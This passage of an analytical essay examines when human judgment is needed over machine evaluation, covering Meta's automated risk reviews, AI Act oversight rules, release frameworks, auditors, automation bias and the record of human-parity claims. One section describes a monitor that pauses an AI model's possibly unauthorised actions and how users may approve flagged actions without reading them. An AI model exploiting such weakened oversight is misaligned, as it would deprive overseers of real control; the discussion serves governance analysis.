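People have no strong record at the kind of forecast the last row requires. The experts and forecasters in the laboratory trial expected far more successes than occurred. AISI made the opposite error, expecting its network to hold out "for a lot longer", as Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Two errors can't establish how good such experts are in general, but they weaken the argument that people should judge thresholds because they judge them accurately.

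A model could help with the forecast, and Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment risk assessment. That review is odd evidence, since the report is partly about whether Claude can be trusted. Even with a reliable forecast, someone would still have to decide how much risk to impose on people who had no say, and the claim that a person should make that decision is an authority claim.

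### Product risk at Meta

Most decisions about risk are more routine, such as whether a change to a feature might expose private data, harm children or spread false information. At Meta, people made almost all of these assessments until 2025. On 31 May that year, Bobby Allyn and Shannon Bond of NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of them.

Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision listing the risks the AI had identified and the conditions to meet before launch. TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments, NPR reports* adds that the plan extended to sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Meta replied that people would still handle new and complex issues and that it was automating only "low-risk decisions". The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal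 risk and data protection* notes that products in the EU would keep a separate review process.

A former Meta executive warned that automating most of the company's risk assessments would create "higher risks", according to TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* (2025). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American advocacy group, argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* that AI "cannot accurately assess" risks that arise from how technology and society interact, because assessing them takes expertise in several fields. Neither Meta nor its critics published a comparison of human and automated reviews of the same products, so there is no good evidence about which reviews are more accurate.

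Meta's reply also depends on being able to tell in advance which decisions are low-risk. Suppose 20 of 1,000 planned changes carry a serious risk. Meta sends 100 changes to people, including 16 of the risky ones, and a machine approves the other 900. If someone later checks 50 of those 900 at random, there is only about a one in five chance that the sample includes any of the four remaining risky changes. The people who fill in the questionnaire also want to launch the product and may not have thought of the risk themselves, and better AI would not change that.

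In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks replaced manual reviews. But the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 settlement with Meta, then called Facebook, required Mark Zuckerberg and designated compliance officers to certify every quarter that the company's privacy programme met the settlement's terms. They personally face civil and criminal penalties if a certification is false. A machine could not take over that duty, however accurate it was, because the commission wanted a person it could punish.

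### Who has to sign

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act also requires people to oversee AI systems in uses that the Act classes as high-risk, which include marking students' work. The developer must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police. Requiring two people is partly about accuracy, since the second may catch an error that the first missed. The power to override and stop a system also reflects an authority claim.

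Article 14 does not specify who should decide whether to release a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT-6. The EU's code of practice for such models, which companies sign voluntarily, comes closer. Signatories must define tiers of risk for their most capable models and decide whether the risk is acceptable before release. They must make senior executives responsible for managing that risk, with board oversight, and provide for internal checks. In many cases, the code also requires independent outside evaluation. Companies choose who fills the roles it specifies.

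Company frameworks are more specific about who decides. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees them. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the final decision on capability thresholds to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for the policy. Anthropic has since changed some of its governance and review rules.

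Under these texts, a company could use AI to run every test and draft the entire risk report, as long as the right people took responsibility for the conclusion. The decision can also be more than a yes or no. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same model. The company offers Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, to everyone, and lets approved organisations use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

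### Outside auditors

The people who sign off on a model's release for a company usually benefit from it, so critics want someone independent to check their reasoning. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for outside experts to verify developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, as auditors do in other industries. It sets out four levels of assurance and argues that even the best outside assessments of AI companies so far lack features that are standard elsewhere.

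METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* gives an idea of what reviewers could see in one such assessment, which covered part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that the company had removed from the public version of the report, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. This is considerably more than the public gets, but reviewers who depend on a company's documents and answers have to know what to ask for, and they may never learn of a damaging test result that nobody mentions.

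Anthropic went further in 2026, when it gave outside auditors access similar to an employee's. An auditor who can search internal records and talk to staff can look for evidence that the company did not think to offer or preferred not to. The company can still withdraw this access, so the arrangement is weaker than a legal right to inspect.

AI could do much of an auditor's reading, probably faster and more thoroughly. But outsiders want an audit to be accurate and to come from someone who doesn't answer to the developer. An AI auditor built by the developer wouldn't meet the second requirement, however well it performed. One from another company would be more independent, although models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. An independent organisation could use such a model and stake its own reputation on the findings, much as accountants do when they use software.

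### When approval becomes a formality

All these arrangements assume that the person who signs has examined the question. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it, makes that assumption doubtful.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but its accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

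If the experienced radiologists behaved the same way with a program that was right 90% of the time, they would be right in

0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.46 ≈ 0.78

or 78% of cases, which is worse than the program alone. Real use may differ from an experiment in which the researchers planted errors. But the arithmetic shows that adding a human check can lower accuracy, so nobody should assume that it improves safety.

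In a 2021 paper later published as *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed software and by shifting blame to employees who fail to catch its mistakes.

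OpenAI's safeguards for Astra could create a small version of this problem. OpenAI says that when a monitor pauses a task because the model may be doing something unauthorised, users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action before the task continues. The company warns that the monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work. A user who has approved several actions in a row after false alarms may well approve the next one without reading it.

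Article 14 names automation bias and requires developers to make it possible for overseers to stay aware of it. Awareness seems a weak remedy, since reviewers under time pressure can know about the bias and still give in to it. Having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the machine's is a stronger remedy, but it takes longer because they can't just skim the machine's reasoning for errors.

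Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. Airports test their screeners with software that sometimes adds the image of a fake weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, and supervisors record whether the screener notices. An AI company could test its executives the same way, by mixing flawed risk assessments with real ones and publishing the share of flawed ones they sent back.

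## How long the claims lasted, and why some held

The cases so far contain twelve accuracy claims that can be dated. Machines have since reached parity with at least some human raters on five of the tasks, and the other seven claims still stand. The table counts up to December 2026, and a dash marks a step that had not clearly happened by then.

| Task | Claim | Parity on a test | Routine use | Years the claim lasted | What people still do |
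|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking school essays | 1966 | 1995 | 1999 | 29 | Second readings in many exams, rescoring |
| Rating translations as well as crowd workers | 2006 | 2021 | Before 2021 | 15 | Supply ratings to train and test metrics |
| Judging chatbot replies | 2016 | 2023 | 2023 | 7 | Check judges on each new task |
| Applying moderation rules as well as lightly trained moderators | 2018 | 2023 | 2026 | 5 | Write the rules, decide serious cases |
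| Checking the steps of a proof | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 | Under 2 | Check that the theorem is the intended one |
| Recognising new kinds of abuse | 2018 | — | — | Over 8 so far | Notice them and decide whether they break the rules |
| Grading search results | 2023 | No fair test | 2022 | Over 3 so far | Grade passages for TREC |
| Judging answers on dangerous technical subjects | 2025 | — | — | Nearly 2 so far | Grade research plans |
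| Marking written proofs | 2025 | — | — | Nearly 2 so far | Set the marks that graders have to match |
| Rating translations as well as skilled linguists | 2025 | Disputed | Before 2021 | 1 so far | Mark errors in the best translations |
| Judging professional work | 2025 | — | — | 1 so far | Compare finished work |
| Marking university essays | 2026 | — | — | Under 1 so far | Nearly all of it |

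Some of these dates are uncertain. Page wrote down the objections to computer essay grading in 1966 to answer them, but the first organised protest came in 2013, 18 years after his program had outdone panels of judges on the Praxis essays. Parity could also be dated to 1967, when an earlier version's grades were hard to tell from those of individual teachers at one school. The 1995 test is the better one, but using the 1967 result would mean the claim lasted one year instead of 29. The 2006 warning about translation concerned BLEU, and the 2016 paper on chatbots said only that researchers might always need human evaluations. Counting both as claims about machines in general makes such claims look more prone to fail.

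The most disputed date is for translation. Rankings by Proietti and colleagues would date parity with expert raters to 2025. In June 2026, *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* reported that Gemini 3 Flash's ratings correlated with native speakers' at 0.73 or more in each of five languages, whereas the ratings of annotators using the same protocol typically correlate with one another at 0.48. But the 0.48 comes from a different group of people rating a different set of translations, and correlations depend a good deal on how much the translations differ in quality.

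In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) replaced each human annotator in turn with a model on a public test set and measured whether agreement fell. It fell significantly for all four models on English to German translations and for three of the four on Chinese to English, where the exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models had most trouble with minor errors, which increasingly determine how the best translation systems rank. Two people's marks for minor errors matched with an F1 of 0.33, while the models' marks matched people's with an F1 of only 0.12 to 0.17. The models were not the strongest available in October, and two of them ran with their reasoning switched off, so newer ones might close the gap. The human annotators were also unreliable, with agreement well below the 0.667 that researchers usually want. It is therefore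 still unclear whether models can match experts.

Automated evaluation came into routine use four years after it reached parity with human judges for school essays, and about three years after for moderation. For translation and search, routine use came before parity. Zouhar and Kocmi say translation researchers skip human evaluation because it is slow and complicated to set up, a reason that would apply even if the automatic metrics were bad.

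### Claims that have not had time to fail

The five claims that failed lasted a median of 7 years. That figure is too low as an estimate of the median for all such claims, because it leaves out those that have not yet failed. For example, a claim made in 2025 can be among the failures only if it failed within two years, and if it lasts for 20, it will not be included until 2045.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it was observed. Each time a claim fails, the method calculates what share of the claims still under observation survived.

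1. Nine claims lasted long enough to be compared with the one about the steps of a proof, which failed after 20 months. Eight of the nine survived that point.
2. Five claims reached 5 years, when the moderation claim failed, and four survived.
3. Four claims reached 7 years, when the chatbot claim failed, and three survived.

The estimated share of claims that outlast 7 years is

8/9 × 4/5 × 3/4 ≈ 0.53

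The share doesn't fall below half until the next failure, at 15 years, so including the claims that haven't failed raises the median from 7 years to 15. If essay parity came in 1967, the medians are 5 and 7 years. Twelve claims are too few for a precise estimate, but leaving out the ones that haven't failed always lowers it.

### The three kinds of claim

Validity claims have held up better than accuracy claims, partly because, by definition, no agreement score can refute them. Other evidence could have refuted them, but it mostly supported them. Perelman's gibberish essays got high marks from scoring software, a search run designed to score well with the automated judge rose 23 places, and simulated patients did not fail where real patients did. The committee on Yang–Mills theory found that the theorem offered as a test was slightly too weak. Validity claims usually stop applying when the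 machine they criticize is replaced, as happened with the criticisms of BLEU.

No test can refute an authority claim either. *New Test for Computers*, a blog post from April 2013, raised the prospect of writing a college essay that no human would ever read. Poibeau (2022), in *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation*, argued that replacing people with machines was not a desirable goal. Both objections would still apply if machines improved.

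But institutions can ignore an authority claim. By 2020, at most seven years after the teachers' statement, the Pearson Test of English was scoring essays without a human reader. Meta planned to let software make most of its routine decisions about product risk. Regulators backed the claims that held best, as in Ofqual's rule on high-stakes marking and the American settlement that requires Mark Zuckerberg to certify Meta's privacy programme personally. These are only a handful of cases, but they suggest looking at who can enforce an authority claim before forecasting how long it will last.

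### Whether claims now fail sooner

Listed by the date of the claim, the five claims that failed lasted 29, 15, 7, 5 and under 2 years. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from when people made the claims. GPT-4 reached parity with humans on both chatbot replies and moderation in 2023, and the moderation claim lasted two years less only because critics had made it two years later.

A fairer measure is the number of failures per year that a claim was exposed to the machines of the time. Before 2023, the claims in the table had stood for about 60 years in total and two had failed, or one every 30 years. Since then, they have stood for about 17 years in total and three have failed, or one every 6 years. If the rate had stayed the same, three or more of the five failures would come in the later period about 7% of the time. Dating essay parity to 1967 raises that to about 23%. One model accounts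 for two of the three recent failures, so they are not independent.

Tests that stayed the same give better evidence that machines improved. On JudgeBench, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right answer far more reliably than GPT-4o. Claims probably do fail sooner now, partly because machines have improved, but the shrinking lags between claims and their failures greatly exaggerate the change.

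### Clinical judgment against formulas

Psychologists have argued for much longer over a similar question, whether an expert or a formula better predicts what will happen to a patient, prisoner or student when both use the same facts. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the comparisons back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parole cases in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were in each prisoner's favour. Three prison psychiatrists predicted success on parole slightly better than his count did, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

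Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 such studies. The formula did at least as well as the experts in all of them, after a correction to one. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reported the same pattern in nearly 100 studies. The fullest count, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, covered 136 studies:

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
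| Formula clearly better | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Expert clearly better | 8 |

"Clearly" meant a difference about as large as the one between 50% and 60% accuracy. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight exceptions had no subject or profession in common, and neither training nor experience made much difference.

Claims that people judge more accurately did far worse for predicting outcomes such as reoffending than for evaluating essays or translations. One reason is that a parole board's predictions can be checked against whether the prisoner reoffended. A program that rates translations is usually scored on how closely it matches human ratings, even when those ratings are wrong. People lost their advantage more readily in evaluation tasks that have an independent right answer, such as checking long factual answers.

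The formulas also depended on people more than the tally suggests. In a 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia, a scale based on 30 ratings correctly identified 85% of the patients who did not improve, compared with 49% for the psychiatrists. But people had made those ratings from interviews and case histories, and some required a lot of interpretation, such as whether a patient's character was oral or anal. The scale replaced only the last step, combining the observations. Physicians who write a rubric for a model to apply have divided the work in much the same way.

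Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a formula can beat the expert it imitates. For each of 29 clinicians, he fitted an equation to reproduce the clinician's ratings of personality tests. Every equation predicted the patients' diagnoses better than the clinician it came from, because it applied the same weights every time. Grove and Meehl count 15 studies that found this effect, though it is small. The effect helps explain how a metric trained on careless ratings can be more accurate than the raters.

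#### The broken leg

Meehl allowed that people should sometimes overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but you know that he has just broken his leg. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one will keep him at home. An automated grader could fail in the same way on an unfamiliar but correct proof, or on an insult that someone coined last week.

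Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who were free to override a formula tended to find too many "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula. Suppose a formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and 10 of its errors involve a decisive fact that only an expert would notice. An expert who corrects just those 10 raises the total to 810. If the expert also overrides the formula in 100 ordinary cases, 80 of which it had right, and is right in only half of them, the total falls to 780. Human review can still be useful, but the reviewer has to judge correctly when to intervene as well as what the right answer is.

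#### Why the experts kept their jobs

By 1996, 42 years after Meehl's book, only a minority of practitioners accepted its conclusion. Grove and Meehl thought the biggest reason was poor education. They also blamed fear of unemployment, since if 18 of the 20 social workers who write reports for a court are unnecessary, those 18 have reason to worry about their jobs. They thought other professionals had built their self-respect on the skill in question, were attached to theories that added nothing to the predictions, or disliked being beaten by a computer.

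These explanations come from people who had won the argument about accuracy and were frustrated that it hadn't mattered. They are less convincing on the objection that formulas treat people as objects. Grove and Meehl answered that caring about someone means making the decision most likely to help them, and they called it immoral to prefer a worse method because it feels warmer. That answer works better for a patient who wants to recover than for a prisoner who wants to put his case to someone he can argue with, because a more accurate forecast doesn't replace a hearing.

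Clinicians largely chose their own methods and kept them for decades after losing the comparisons. Meta's reviewers mostly worked for contractors, and Meta planned to shift most of their work within a year while the evidence was still in dispute. Who controls the budget may predict the time between parity with humans and routine use better than any measure of accuracy.

### Forecasts that came too early

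People who expected machines to take over soon have a poor record too. In 1954 Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University, helped demonstrate a program that translated a few Russian sentences. Hutchins (2004) quotes his forecast that machine translation in important fields might be "an accomplished fact" in five years, perhaps three. In 1966 the ALPAC report found no machine translation of general scientific text and no immediate prospect of any.

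Other forecasts of the period missed by decades. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016). A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between 1972 and 1989. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. Page's forecast about essays was also wrong about typing, but largely right about grading.

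Muehlhauser also warns that people exaggerate this record. Simon is often mocked for writing in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep many jobs in which machines had less of an advantage. Marvin Minsky denied making the most notorious prediction, that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years.

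Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the opposite direction, by expecting progress to take longer than it did. GPT-4 was matching lightly trained moderators only five years after Selman said the necessary ethical reasoning was at least 20 years away. No More Marking concluded in November 2022 that AI was ten years from being useful to it, but was using AI judges by 2025. A forecaster who had learned only from the failures of the 1950s would have made the same mistake. Those failures justify wide margins of error, but not adding 20 years to every estimate.

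### How far the record can support a forecast

The table covers only twelve claims, which are included because people argued about them. It leaves out claims that failed quickly and without dispute, since nobody campaigned against machines that mark multiple-choice tests, for example. It also leaves out tasks that nobody has tried to automate, where the claim may hold for another century. The first omission makes the share of claims that fail look too low, the second makes it look too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger. That share is therefore close to useless for predicting whether a claim about a new task will fail. The omissions matter less for comparisons within a case, such as the finding that programs matched crowd workers before they matched professionals.

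Researchers also often defined parity after the machine already existed. In 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* defined parity in translation as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. A small test makes this definition easier to meet because it can detect only large differences. The paper warned that parity on one test set does not carry over to other subjects or languages. Five months later, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), professional translators compared whole documents and preferred the human versions.

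The same happened to three translation directions at the 2019 WMT contest. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) repeated the evaluation with more proficient raters, more of the surrounding text and no reference translation. All but one of the claims of parity or better failed. These were tests of translation, but tests of raters can be changed in the same ways. An announced parity date is best treated as the earliest possible date, and forecasts based on such dates will tend to be too early by a year or, as with essays, by decades.

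Leaked test data can also inflate a judge's scores. MT-Bench, SummEval and the WMT ratings are all public, so a recent model may have seen the human verdicts in training. Leakage cannot explain PEG's result on the Praxis essays, because the marks were hidden. It also doesn't seem to have changed the findings of Almaghout and colleagues, whose models performed about as well on an internal set covering 70 language pairs as on the public one. Leakage is a good reason to distrust a single recent score on an old benchmark, but it is weak grounds for doubting that judges have improved.

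The greatest difficulty in measuring how long a claim lasted is that people change it when it fails. In 2006, the claim was that evaluating translation quality needed human judgment. After metrics had overtaken crowd workers, *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* concluded in November 2025 that progress required annotations from skilled linguists. Its evidence came from translations close to human quality, which are hard to evaluate. The table counts these as two claims, one that failed after 15 years and one that is a year old. They could also be counted as a single claim that has lasted 20 years and still stands. Either count can be defended, and the choice changes every lag calculated above.

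Narrowing a claim is often honest, since it can reflect a real discovery about where machines fall short. But it makes a forecast that "human judgment" will or won't be needed almost impossible to score, unless the forecast names the rater, the material and the test. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, whom Muehlhauser quotes, expected a period in which people would "determine the criteria, and perform the evaluations" while computers did the routine work. He thought it might last 10 years or 500. Machines now perform many of the evaluations of school essays and ordinary chatbot replies, but people still determine most of the criteria.
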